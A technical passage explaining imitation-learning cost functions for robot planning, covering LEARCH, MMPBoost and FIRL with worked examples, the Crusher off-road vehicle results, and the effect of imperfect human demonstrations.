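MMPBoost has to solve a complete linear planning problem inside every round of boosting. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues replaced it in 2009 with LEARCH (short for "LEArning to seaRCH"), which they found simpler, faster to converge and usually better in its final result. LEARCH adds each regressor directly to the cost function, as in the police example, but it adds it to the *logarithm* of the cost. Write s for the log-cost, so that the cost of a cell is exp(s(f(x))). The whole algorithm is:

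1. Start with s = 0 everywhere, which gives every cell a cost of 1.
2. For each training map, compute exp(s(f(x))) for every cell and subtract the cell's loss.
3. Run the planner on the result to find the loss-augmented path.
4. Put the feature vectors on that path into a data set with the label +1, and those on the demonstration with the label −1. Weight each by its number of visits.
5. After all the maps, train a regressor or classifier h on the data set.
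6. Replace s with s + αh, where α is a small step size that may shrink over time.
7. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds T, then return exp(s) as the cost function.

Bagnell illustrates the loop with a robot on a small grid. When every cell costs the same, the planned path runs straight to the goal, through a bush that the teacher drove around. The bush's features get the label +1, and the grass on the teacher's detour gets −1. The next plan avoids the bush but runs over a rock, so the following round's data includes the rock.

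The visit counts in step 4 have to match the way the planner adds up costs. In an example from Silver and colleagues, a planner on a square grid multiplies a cell's cost by √2 when the path crosses it diagonally, so a diagonal crossing counts as √2 visits. If the planner averages the cost over the robot's width, every cell in that width gets a share of the visit.

### Why the logarithm?

LEARCH's cost function is an exponential, which is always positive, so LEARCH never has to correct zero or negative costs before it calls A*. Each time a regressor lowers the log-cost of grass, its cost moves closer to zero but stays positive.

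Working with the log also means that each round multiplies the cost by exp(αh) instead of adding to it. If boulder and road both start at a cost of 1, ten rounds that each add 0.5 to the boulder's log-cost multiply its cost by about 148. Ten rounds that each subtract 0.5 from the road's log-cost divide its cost by the same factor, so the boulder's cost becomes about 22,000 times the road's. If the same steps acted on the cost itself, the boulder would reach 6 and the road −4, and A* cannot use a negative cost.

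Ratliff and colleagues think this wide range suits outdoor robots, because most ground is nearly harmless to them and a few places are very dangerous. They derive the update by replacing the squared distance between old and new weights, which ordinary gradient descent penalises, with a form of relative entropy. The best update then becomes w ← w·exp(−αg), which tends to produce a few large values and many small ones. LEARCH applies the same rule to a function.

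The update rule lowers the objective if the step is short enough. Let g be the functional gradient and c the current cost. The update replaces c with c·exp(−λg) for some positive step size λ, so the cost falls where g is positive and rises where g is negative, which always opposes the gradient. This argument requires the exact gradient, while LEARCH follows a regressor's approximation of it. Bagnell notes that he and Grubb later published a variant that has a proof of convergence and properly handles the kinks in the objective.

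### Stopping early

LEARCH has no penalty on the size of the cost function, but limiting the number of rounds has a similar effect. If each regressor's output lies between −1 and 1, the log-cost cannot exceed the sum of the step sizes, and a function made of 20 small trees cannot be as complex as one made of 2,000. Using a weaker regressor also keeps the cost function simple, because each round adds less complexity.

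The designer still has to choose T, the step sizes and the type of regressor, usually by holding out some demonstrations as a validation set and selecting the settings that do best on them.

### Linear regressors and the occasional tree

The simplest h is a linear function of the features. A sum of linear functions is linear, so after any number of rounds the cost is exp(w·f(x)), with one weight per feature. Ratliff and colleagues compared this log-linear version with linear maximum margin planning on an overhead image, again using only blurred greyscale copies as features. The linear method produced a nearly flat cost map and shortest-distance paths. The log-linear version needed six rounds to find a cost function that reproduced the expert's behaviour on a held-out region. It also outperformed the linear method on a more realistic problem with colour and texture features.

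This result changes the interpretation of the MMPBoost experiment on similar features, where the linear method also failed and boosted trees fixed the problem. Much of the difficulty was apparently the narrow range of costs, because an exponential can overcome it without constructing any features.

However, an exponential can't solve the police car problem, because exp(w·f) always rises with w·f and so ranks individual steps exactly as the linear function does. If going fast has a lower cost than going slowly on an empty road, it also has a lower cost next to a police car, and only a constructed feature can reverse that ranking.

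Log-linear LEARCH fixes one flaw of the linear method, its sensitivity to the units of the features. With least-squares regression, the weight update becomes w ← w − αM⁻¹g, where g is the ordinary gradient and M is a matrix that sums the products of the feature values along both paths. Recording steepness in units a tenth of the size makes its values ten times larger, but multiplying by M⁻¹ makes its weight update ten times smaller, so the change in cost stays the same.

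To get conjunctions as well, Ratliff and colleagues combined the two ideas. LEARCH runs with linear regressors until it stops making progress. It then trains one small regression tree on the current data set and adds the tree's output as a new feature, as MMPBoost does, instead of adding it to the log-cost. Later linear rounds adjust the tree's weight. The final cost function is the exponential of a linear function whose features include a handful of trees. A robot can evaluate it faster than a sum of hundreds of neural networks, which takes longer to evaluate with every round of training.

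### Footsteps and grasps

Two of the case studies replace the path with a single choice, so the "planner" computes the cost of every option and picks the one with the lowest cost. Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa first described these case studies in *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, and the LEARCH paper repeated them with some changes.

LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, had to choose its next foothold from 961 points on a 31 by 31 grid ahead of the foot. An operator supplied examples by steering the robot across rocky terrain. Some features described the pose, such as the distance from the new foothold to the other feet and the size of the triangle of support. Others described the shape of the ground. The regressors were small neural networks with 15 hidden units.

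The operator liked to place the feet in cracks, which give a firm hold, and the learned cost function also gave cracks a lower cost. On flat ground, it kept the steps within the robot's reach. In the earlier version, which added its regressors to the cost, the loss had to stay between 0 and 1 or the results did not generalise. The exponentiated version worked with a squared-distance loss, which has no upper limit. This is some evidence that the wider range of costs matters in practice, but Ratliff and colleagues show only pictures of footstep sequences and give no error rate.

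The grasping study used a three-fingered robotic hand. Given a direction of approach, the algorithm chose among 2,496 combinations of 48 hand rotations, 13 finger spreads and 4 distances from the object. The LEARCH paper reports 23 training examples, all grasps that a person selected in simulation on animal-like shapes. The first report gives 23 in a caption but 27 in the text. The researchers held out one example at a time and trained on the rest. Their loss measured the distance between the fingertips of two grasps under the best matching of fingers, so grasps that differ only by a symmetry of the hand count as the same.

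Most of the predictions on held-out examples looked sensible, though Ratliff and colleagues report that a few grasps were unstable. In a more informative failure, the learned system held a shark by its fins, which people avoid because fins bend. Boosting can build conjunctions of features that the designer didn't think of, but it can't add information that the features lack. Here the atomic features described only the object's local shape, so no combination of them could reveal whether a part was flexible.

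### Crusher

The largest test used Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Before each drive, Crusher received a cost map computed from satellite images and aerial laser scans. Engineers had made these maps by classifying the terrain and assigning each class a cost by hand. With LEARCH, someone instead drew a few example routes on the aerial image.

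Ratliff and colleagues tried four kinds of regressor: linear functions, neural networks, regression trees, and linear functions with occasional trees as features. The fully nonlinear ones often overfitted, doing better on the training paths but worse on the validation paths. Linear functions with a few simple trees did well on both and gave the best results overall. Ratliff and colleagues remark that engineers' own cost functions are often similar, mostly linear with a few special cases. Silver and colleagues varied the number of trees from none to nine on data from the vehicle's onboard sensors. The first few trees reduced the validation loss, but adding more eventually increased it.

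The main offline comparison covered about 60 square kilometres at a resolution of 60 centimetres. A team member who had not worked directly on the overhead maps drew the validation routes. The loss averaged 1 − exp(−d²/σ²) over the planned path, where d is the distance to the nearest point on the drawn route and σ sets the scale. It is 0 when the paths coincide and approaches 1 when they are far apart. The engineered map had an average loss of 0.675 and the LEARCH map 0.551, which is 18 per cent lower. Both losses are high, so even the better map often led the planner away from the drawn route. LEARCH here included corrections for imperfectly drawn examples, so the trees and the exponential do not account for all of the improvement.

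A smaller comparison, on a site of 2 square kilometres, separates some of the causes:

| Cost map | Expert's time | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned costs for terrain classes | 60 minutes | 0.56 |
| LEARCH, using only the same terrain classes | not separately reported | 0.52 |
| LEARCH, using all the features | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

LEARCH set the costs slightly better than the engineer even when using only the five terrain classes. It improved further with the full set of features, because sorting the terrain into classes discards information that matters for driving. The comparison covers only one site and one engineer, but the time saved matches the team's wider experience. Preparing a map for a field test used to take one or two days, whereas drawing examples took one or two hours.

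LEARCH maps became the default for Crusher's field tests in 2007 and 2008. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reported more than 150 kilometres of driving with them. The total later passed 600 kilometres in tests monitored by the sponsor, with hundreds more in other tests. Courses were up to 20 kilometres long, with waypoints 200 to 1,000 metres apart.

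Most of those kilometres show only that the maps were good enough to use. Two direct comparisons, at different sites and several months apart, tested whether they were better than the old ones. In each, Crusher drove the same course with both maps, and the score was the cost that its onboard sensors assigned to the ground it crossed.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
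|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly further on both courses, but faster and over easier ground. The total cost was 23 per cent lower on the first course and 15 per cent on the second. The scoring is reasonably fair, since it used the onboard cost function, which engineers had tuned by hand for years without LEARCH. The sample is small, with one run per map on each course. Silver and colleagues treated each stretch between waypoints as an independent trial. On that basis, the improvement in average cost was significant at the 5 per cent level, and the improvement in speed only at the 10 per cent level.

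### The cost function depends on the planner

Later the team also used LEARCH for the onboard cost function. Engineers had made 145 structural changes and more than 300 parameter changes to their version over more than three years. The learned version was trained on data from about 3 kilometres of driving, which took a few hours to collect. Silver and colleagues then compared several versions over more than 150 kilometres.

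Crusher has a long-range planner that ignores the vehicle's turning limits and a short-range planner that respects them. When the team trained the cost function with the long-range planner, Crusher drove too aggressively, and its rate of safety stops was twice that of the engineered system (0.054 against 0.027 per stretch between waypoints). A planner that can turn freely will go round an obstacle even if the obstacle costs only a little more than the ground beside it. The short-range planner, which steered the vehicle, needed a bigger difference in cost. When the team trained with the short-range planner, the rate fell to 0.034. When they also replaced each demonstration, before training, with the closest manoeuvre this planner could perform, the rate was 0.030, not significantly different from the engineered system's, and Crusher drove slightly faster.

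LEARCH learns costs that make one particular planner imitate the demonstrator, so these costs depend on the planner as well as on what the demonstrator values. Another planner may need different costs to produce the same driving.

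## How does FIRL build features from logical conjunctions?

FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning) works out a reward for every state, whereas MMPBoost and LEARCH correct a cost function where the planner's path and the demonstrated path differ. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) intended FIRL for designers who can list many atomic features but don't know which ones matter or how they combine. It takes that list, the MDP without its reward, and the demonstrations, and returns a reward function and the features that function uses. Each feature is a logical conjunction such as "fast and police near".

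FIRL alternates between an optimisation step, which finds a reward for each state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal, and a fitting step, which approximates this reward with a regression tree that tests atomic features. The leaves of the tree become the features for the next round.

### The optimisation step

Linear maximum margin planning uses a fixed set of features and allows slack, at a penalty, when they can't explain a demonstration. FIRL instead requires the reward to satisfy the demonstrations and penalizes it for departing from the current features. A large penalty in some part of the state space means that the features there are too coarse.

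At every stage, the current features sort the states into groups, with each state in exactly one group. At the start there are no features, so all the states form a single group. Write R̄(s) for the average reward in the group that contains state s. In outline, the optimisation step is to

minimise Σₛ [R(s) − R̄(s)]²

subject to three conditions:

- V(s) = Q(s, a), if the demonstrator took action a in state s
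- V(s) ≥ Q(s, b) + ε, for every other action b in that state
- V(s) ≥ Q(s, b), for every action b in a state without a demonstration

Here Q(s, b) = R(s) + γE[V(s′)] is the value of taking action b and then continuing from the next state s′, and ε is the margin. The objective measures how much the reward varies within each group, and it is zero when one reward value per group is enough to explain all the demonstrator's actions.

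The margin also rules out a constant reward, which would otherwise have the lowest possible objective.

The values V(s) depend on the rewards, so the programme treats both as unknowns and solves for them together. The conditions are linear in these unknowns and the objective is quadratic, so this is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably. The third condition is looser than true optimality because it stops V(s) from being too low but allows it to be too high. The programme can therefore set too high a value for a state that nobody demonstrated.

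### The fitting step

The optimisation step produces rewards for the states of one environment, and these cannot be applied directly to another road. The fitting step turns them into rules by building a regression tree. The tree starts with all the states and splits them by the yes-or-no feature that brings the rewards on each side closest to that side's average. It then splits each side again in the same way. The answers along the path from the root to a leaf form a conjunction, such as "fast, and not near police". The corresponding constructed feature equals 1 for the states in that leaf and 0 for all others.

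If the tree kept splitting, it would eventually reproduce every arbitrary detail of the provisional reward. FIRL therefore looks for the smallest tree that keeps the demonstrated actions optimal when every state receives the average reward of its leaf. Budhraja and Oates (2016), in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as selecting a sub-tree without a significant loss of fit.

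The next optimisation step uses the new leaves as its groups. Once a constant reward in each leaf can satisfy all the conditions with the full margin, the objective falls to zero and further rounds cannot reduce it.

Because the leaves refer only to atomic features, the reward applies to any environment in which those features have a meaning.

### One round by hand

Suppose a driver meets ten traffic scenes, which come up at random regardless of what the driver does. Police are near in two of them. The driver can go fast or slowly in each scene, so there are 20 combinations of scene and speed, each with its own reward. The demonstrator goes fast in the eight scenes without police and slowly in the other two.

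The driver's speed doesn't affect which scene comes next, so the conditions only compare the two rewards within each scene. With a margin of 1, the reward for the speed the demonstrator chose must be at least 1 higher than the reward for the other speed.

In the first round, the optimisation step keeps all 20 rewards as close as it can to their common average. The best solution gives +0.5 to every chosen speed and −0.5 to every rejected one. (Adding the same constant to all 20 makes no difference.)

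| Situation | Number of combinations | Reward from the optimisation step | Average in the tree's leaf | Reward in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, no police | 8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Fast, police near | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Slow, no police | 8 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Slow, police near | 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |

The squared differences from the average add up to 5. Splitting on speed gives averages of +0.3 for fast driving and −0.3 for slow driving, which reduces the total to 3.2. Splitting on police does not yet reduce the total, because every scene contributes one +0.5 and one −0.5, so the average is zero on both sides. The same is true of the lane and any other feature that describes only the scene, so the tree splits on speed.

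With only two leaves, fast driving is the better choice even next to the police. Splitting the fast branch on whether police are near separates its rewards perfectly. The reward for slow driving, −0.3, is now lower than the reward for fast driving with no police and higher than the reward for fast driving near police. The demonstrated speed is optimal in all ten scenes, and the tree stops at three leaves: "slow", "fast and no police" and "fast and police near".

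In round 2, rewards of 0, +1 and −1 for these leaves meet every margin without any variation inside a leaf. These are the driver's true rewards, but wider gaps would also fit. The tree could equally have split the slow branch, which would have produced a bonus for slowing down near police. That bonus and a penalty for speeding near police fit these demonstrations equally well, because the demonstrations only compare two speeds in the same scene.

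The example also depends on police being rare. If they were near in five of the ten scenes, fast and slow driving would both average zero after the optimisation step. No single test would then reduce the variation, although testing speed and police together would remove all of it. A tree that chooses one test at a time might start with an irrelevant feature and need extra leaves.

### Conflicting demonstrations

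Suppose the recordings include the same police scene twice, and the driver goes slowly the first time and fast the second. The conditions then require each speed to beat the other by ε, which no reward can satisfy. Maximum margin planning uses slack to absorb such conflicts, but the conditions above have none.

Levine and colleagues define the problem in a way that excludes contradictory recordings. They describe the input as example traces from an optimal policy, and the policy that FIRL recovers is deterministic, so it takes only one action in each state. Anyone with contradictory recordings has to resolve the conflict before solving the optimisation programme, for instance by keeping the more frequent action, or add slack to the programme.

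A mistake that contradicts nothing can instead complicate the reward. Suppose the driver doesn't notice one of the two police cars, the one in the left lane, and speeds past it. The conditions can still be satisfied, but only if the tree makes another split, perhaps on lane, so that speeding past police on the left earns a reward. Levine and colleagues saw FIRL learn an overly complex reward of this kind in later tests with noisy demonstrations.

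### The lawful driver and the outlaw

The main comparison in 2010 used a simulated highway with two artificial drivers. Both like to go fast, but the "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right-hand lane, and the "outlaw" speeds except near police cars. The tasks require conjunctions because the best speed depends on the lane for one driver and on nearby police cars for the other. Many of the available features were irrelevant to both drivers.

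Levine and colleagues report three measures. Misprediction is the percentage of actions the learned policy gets wrong. Feature distance is the gap between the learned policy's feature expectations and the demonstrator's. The third is average speed, on a scale where other traffic moves at 1 and the car can reach 4.

| Method | Lawful: misprediction | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: speed |
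|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
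| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

FIRL mispredicts 22.9 per cent of the lawful driver's actions, a modest improvement on 27.0 per cent for linear maximum margin planning, but the resulting driving is very different. FIRL's car travels at close to the demonstrator's speed, while the linear method's car drives a short distance, then slows to the speed of traffic and stays at that speed. FIRL's feature distance is about a quarter of the linear method's on both tasks.

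The measures disagree because misprediction counts every wrong action equally. Changing lanes one step late may do no harm, but slowing down for no reason and never speeding up again ruins the drive. A car can make few such errors and still behave very differently from the demonstrator.

Average speed can also be misleading. The version of MMPBoost that started from a speed feature matched the lawful driver's average speed exactly, but videos of its policy show the car sometimes speeding in the right-hand lane. The policy it learned from the outlaw driver drove faster than that driver and often sped past police cars.

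### Why boosting fell short

Ordinary MMPBoost did no better than the linear method it extends, even though boosting can build the conjunctions that these tasks need. Levine and his colleagues tried a range of settings and reported results for decision trees of depth 5, over eight rounds. A tree that can test five features in a row can easily represent "fast and police near", so limited tree depth does not explain the result.

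One cause is that MMPBoost never discards a feature. The penalty on squared weights shrinks them but rarely sets any to exactly zero. When many features are irrelevant, their small weights can together outweigh those of the few relevant features.

Levine and colleagues therefore built the two modified versions in the table. Each began with a single feature, an indicator for either driving at speed 1 or being in the middle lane, and could add others only through the boosted trees. The speed version had an advantage, since the researchers picked its feature knowing that the other algorithms wrongly drove at that speed. Both versions ran for 16 rounds and improved on ordinary MMPBoost, but both still broke the rules that define the two drivers.

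Levine and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to MMPBoost training its trees on only two paths, while FIRL fits its tree to a reward for every state. In the FIRL example, eight of the 20 data points are for slow driving on an empty road, for which the first boosted tree had no data.

The rewards at those eight points come from the optimisation step, not from extra observations of the driver. Where the demonstrations don't determine a reward, this step keeps it close to the group average. Covering the whole state space protects FIRL from the side effects of a new feature, but it adds no evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

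It also limits the size of the problem. The map in Crusher's main offline comparison had roughly 167 million cells. FIRL's quadratic programme would have to solve for a reward and a value for each cell, while LEARCH only needs a planner that can find a path across them. Arora and Doshi note that even on ordinary problems, the regression makes a round of FIRL slower than a round of maximum margin planning or of Abbeel and Ng's projection method, though FIRL needs fewer rounds.

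The comparison is also limited because it comes from the paper that introduced FIRL, and it uses a task with many distractors and the kind of reward FIRL can express. MMPBoost had done well in its own tests, where engineers had chosen most of the features for their relevance to driving.

### Constructing features and selecting them

FIRL uses the same tree to construct new features and to select which ones the reward may use. Each split adds an atomic feature to a conjunction, and any feature that the final tree never tests drops out of the reward. MMPBoost constructs features without selecting among them.

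Other methods construct features and select them in separate stages. Baimukashev and colleagues work with continuous measurements, such as positions and velocities, and first construct a large set of polynomial candidates. Ten measurements give 65 candidates if the set includes the measurements themselves, their squares and every product of two different measurements. Polynomials are useful here because a policy that matches the demonstrator's expected totals for both x and x² also matches the average and spread of x. The selection stage then keeps the candidates whose values along a trajectory correlate best with the trajectory's probability.

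This approach doesn't require a designer to think of "police near" in advance, but someone still has to provide the measurements. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) similarly builds nonlinear functions of the raw states in the demonstrations and keeps a few of them. Published 14 years after FIRL, it describes the literature on learning compact rewards automatically as limited.

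### One leaf per state

FIRL's tree puts each state in exactly one leaf, so exactly one constructed feature is active at a time. This suits the police example but is inefficient when preferences add up. Suppose a driver has ten independent likes and dislikes, each worth a fixed bonus or penalty. A linear reward needs only ten weights, but a tree needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations, and FIRL has to work out each leaf's reward separately.

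Choi and Kim made this criticism in 2013 when they introduced a method that lets several conjunctions apply to the same state. They compared it with FIRL using optimal demonstrations in objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The true reward was +1 in states close to objects of two particular colours, −2 in states close to the first colour but not the second, and 0 elsewhere. Their method found four features, while FIRL produced 21. Policies based on FIRL's reward also earned less true reward than policies based on theirs.

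Choi and Kim attribute the gap mainly to FIRL's limit of one feature per state. That can't be the full explanation, because a tree with two tests and three leaves would represent this reward exactly, and FIRL didn't find it. One possible reason is that FIRL fits the tree to a provisional reward that the demonstrations only partly determine, and distance tests on irrelevant colours may happen to fit that reward well.

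They also ran FIRL on a highway task much like the outlaw's, with 200 steps of optimal driving as the demonstration. FIRL failed to find good features, and the reward it learned looked very different from the true one. This result fits poorly with the 2010 table. Part of the difference may be that the two experiments measured different things, since a car can imitate a driver closely even if its reward is wrong in places it seldom visits. The result still shows that FIRL can fail when the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

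FIRL's trees also need discrete features, so a designer has to turn each distance into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest police car is within one length or within two. Each test looks at only one feature. A rule such as "keep the gap longer than the braking distance" compares two quantities, so a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of small steps. Budhraja and Oates replace the tree with a neural network partly for this reason, but their method takes longer to run and produces a reward that is harder to read.

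*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) raises similar objections to FIRL. It says FIRL performs well in discrete problems but doesn't suit continuous state spaces, relies on hand-engineered features and requires a reward made of conjunctions. It instead proposes asking people directly about the relevant aspects of a task and learning one feature from each answer before inferring the reward.

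## Do these methods really assume an optimal demonstrator?

In 2011, Levine and colleagues wrote that "such methods assume optimal expert behavior", citing the papers that introduced MMPBoost, LEARCH and their own FIRL. The criticism is part of a single sentence in their summary of earlier work. They did not explain it, though a page later they remarked that "real human demonstrations are rarely optimal".

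Ratliff and colleagues, who developed LEARCH, already agreed with that remark. Two years earlier, they had objected to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching partly because experts "are rarely optimal". The disagreement is therefore about what the methods need from a demonstrator, and "assume" could refer to several different needs.

### What "assume" could mean

On the strictest reading of the assumption, a method works only if some available reward makes every demonstrated action optimal. FIRL comes closest to this, because Levine and colleagues designed it for traces from an optimal policy and included no slack for suboptimal actions. The assumption held in their main test because the highway drivers were programs that followed an optimal policy.

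A looser reading is that the method treats the demonstration as the right answer but lets the learned reward miss it, with a penalty. This describes MMPBoost and LEARCH. Both minimise the maximum margin planning objective, so a mistake adds slack but the algorithm still returns a cost function. Ratliff and colleagues wrote in the MMPBoost paper that a teacher "demonstrates optimal paths", but the algorithm doesn't need this to run.

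The assumption could also be that the demonstrator really is maximising some reward, which the algorithm then recovers. Ratliff and colleagues rejected this assumption from the start, writing in 2006 that maximum margin planning aims only to mimic behaviour and is "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". They compared the difference between IRL and their method to the one between generative learning, which models how the data came about, and discriminative learning, which only learns to predict the right output. In the LEARCH paper, they also call their approach "agnostic as to whether the demonstrating agent is truly trying to minimize" anything.

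This is a fair answer to a claim about motives, but a method that assumes nothing about what the demonstrator wants provides no basis for calling any action a mistake. If the demonstrator drives through a ditch, a robot that goes around the ditch gets a positive loss.

These methods still assume, as Silver and colleagues stated in 2010, that at least one allowable cost function makes the robot's planner reproduce the demonstration, or nearly so. Whether this holds depends on the features and the planner as well as on the person. A sensible driver can violate the assumption. Suppose the driver heads straight for the goal, sees that the way ahead is a dead end, and turns back. Each decision was reasonable given what the driver could see, but the recording looks as if the driver had planned the whole loop, and a planner that can see the dead end would never choose it. A driver who always takes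 bumpy ground by mistake, however, satisfies the assumption, because a low cost for bumpy ground reproduces every path.

### Ten choices at a junction

A repeated choice shows what slack does with mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator comes to the same junction ten times, takes route A eight times and route B twice, and both routes end in the same place. Let g be the reward for A minus the reward for B. With a margin of 1, each choice of A requires g to be at least 1, and each choice of B requires g to be at most −1. No reward satisfies both, so the total slack is

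8·max(0, 1 − g) + 2·max(0, 1 + g)

Each term is a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin is met and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

| Gap g between A and B | Total slack, 8 A and 2 B | Total slack, 6 A and 4 B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |

The total is lowest at a gap of 1. Below that, raising g by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.8 on the A choices and adds 0.2 on the B choices. Above 1, the A choices have met their margin, so they add nothing, while the B choices keep increasing the total. The robot therefore takes A every time, as the demonstrator usually did. In this case the more numerous A choices outweigh the two mistakes, so a method with slack does not need every demonstrated choice to be optimal.

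However, the gap would still be 1 if the demonstrator chose A six times out of ten, or 99 times out of 100. The second demonstrator presumably has a stronger preference or makes fewer mistakes, but the learned reward is identical because the size of the gap comes from the margin the designer picked. Probabilistic methods use these frequencies as evidence of how much better A is.

This result depends on the penalty on large weights and on whether the slack is squared. If a single weight sets the gap g and the objective averages the slack over the ten choices, the penalty (λ/2)g² pulls the gap below 1 once λ exceeds 0.6 for the 8–2 split, or 0.2 for the 6–4 split. With squared slack, error rates affect the reward even without a penalty on weights, since the best gap is 0.6 for the 8–2 split and 0.2 for the 6–4 split. Ratliff and colleagues squared the slack in their 2006 map experiments, but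 the objectives in the MMPBoost and LEARCH papers use unsquared slack.

### When features can explain the mistakes

Slack lets the eight correct choices outweigh the two mistakes only if the learner has to treat all ten visits alike. Suppose it happened to rain only on the two visits when the demonstrator took B. With "rain" as a feature, a reward can favour A by 1 in dry weather and B by 1 in the rain. The total slack then falls from 4 to 0, but the learner has wrongly inferred that the demonstrator prefers B in the rain.

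MMPBoost is especially prone to this because of how it trains new features. At a gap of 1, the loss-augmented planner can already match the demonstrator on the eight A visits, so the labels there cancel. On the two rainy visits the planner still takes A, so the next classifier's entire training signal comes from the mistakes. Ratliff and colleagues attributed a difference between the paths to features that were "not yet expressive enough", but a mistake also produces a difference, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two causes.

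Constructing features also makes such coincidences much more likely. Suppose the designer supplies 31 yes-or-no features, as many as in Choi and Kim's highway task, and all of them are irrelevant, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being true on any visit. The chance that a given feature or its negation is true on only the two B visits is 1 in 512, so there is about a 94 per cent chance that none of the 31 fits the mistakes. But two of these features or their negations can be joined into a conjunction in 1,860 ways, and each conjunction has a 0.6 per cent chance of being true on both B visits and false on all eight A visits. On average, about 12 conjunctions fit the mistakes perfectly.

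Because these methods can represent "fast and police near", they can also represent a demonstrator's mistakes. More data helps, because a coincidence over ten visits is unlikely to last for a hundred. Weak regressors, early stopping and held-out demonstrations help for the same reason. None of these helps if the demonstrator makes the same mistake in the held-out data, because a feature that predicts the mistake then lowers the validation loss too.

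### Paths that no cost function can explain

Slack gives much less protection against a very common error, a path that is slightly too long. Suppose a demonstrator crosses a uniform field in 12 cells when 10 would do. If every cell costs c, the demonstration costs 12c and the shortest path costs 10c, so no positive c makes the demonstration cheaper. Ratliff and colleagues call a demonstration like this unachievable.

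Leaving the loss aside, the constraint fails by 2c, so the only way to reduce the violation is to lower c. This is exactly what LEARCH's update does. The planned path supplies ten labels of +1, the demonstration supplies twelve of −1, and all 22 belong to the same feature vector. A least-squares regressor returns their average, about −0.09. With a step size of 0.5, a hundred rounds reduce the cost of the field to about 1 per cent of its starting value, and the path is still not optimal. (Including the loss provides some resistance. At very low costs, the loss-augmented planner may start taking long detours away from the demonstration, which pushes the cost back up. The cost then depends on the size of the loss as much as on the terrain.)

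At the junction, each correct choice of A counteracted the mistaken choices of B. In the field, however, a demonstrator who takes the shortest path agrees with the planner at ordinary costs, so that demonstration produces no update. Even a hundred perfect crossings therefore don't offset one sloppy crossing. The errors also don't cancel each other out, because they can only make the path longer.

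According to Ratliff and colleagues, a high percentage of human demonstrations have this problem to a small degree, and people often draw paths a few per cent longer than necessary. A person might pass a large obstacle on the left when the right was slightly shorter, or stay unusually far away from it. The planner averages costs over an area around the robot, which is a reason to keep obstacles out of that area. Moving further away than that only adds distance, under any cost function. The person may have had a good reason for the detour that the features don't record.

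The damage spreads to other demonstrations because they share the same cost function. Silver and colleagues illustrate this with several paths drawn on one map, one of which swings wide around some obstacles and crosses grass. Repeated updates lower the cost of grass so far that the planner no longer reproduces another path, which it could have matched if grass had cost more.

### Correcting for path length

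In 2008, three years before the criticism, Silver and colleagues listed imperfect expert demonstrations among the problems they had to solve to use these methods on real terrain. One of their solutions was to prevent a path's length from increasing its influence on the update.

Let p be the list of how often the planned path visits each kind of terrain, and d the same list for the demonstration. The ordinary update follows p − d. The normalised update is

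p/‖p‖ − d/‖d‖

where ‖p‖ is the length of the vector p, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the uniform field, p is 10 and d is 12, so the update becomes 10/10 − 12/12 = 0 and the cost of the field stays where it is. If the planned path instead crosses 10 cells of grass and the demonstration follows 12 cells of road, the update is +1 for grass and −1 for road. It still favours the road, as it should.

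Ratliff and colleagues proved that the two updates never point in opposing directions. Multiplying them together entry by entry and adding up the results gives

(‖p‖ + ‖d‖)(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between p and d. This is always positive unless both paths cross the different kinds of terrain in the same proportions, in which case it is zero. The normalised update therefore ignores differences in length but keeps responding to differences in terrain. The implementation by Silver and his co-authors divides by the total number of visits instead of the vector length, with similar results in practice.

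Silver and colleagues tested the correction in two experiments that differed mainly in who made the training paths. In the first, a planner generated the paths from an invented cost function, so every path was optimal, and the ordinary and normalised updates performed about equally well. In the second, people drew the paths on overhead maps, and the normalised update did significantly better on held-out paths. This is good evidence that human imprecision in particular harms the ordinary update. The correction also improved validation loss on data from Crusher's onboard sensors. In the grass illustration, it raised the cost of grass by about 12 per cent, enough for the planner to reproduce the path it had been missing.

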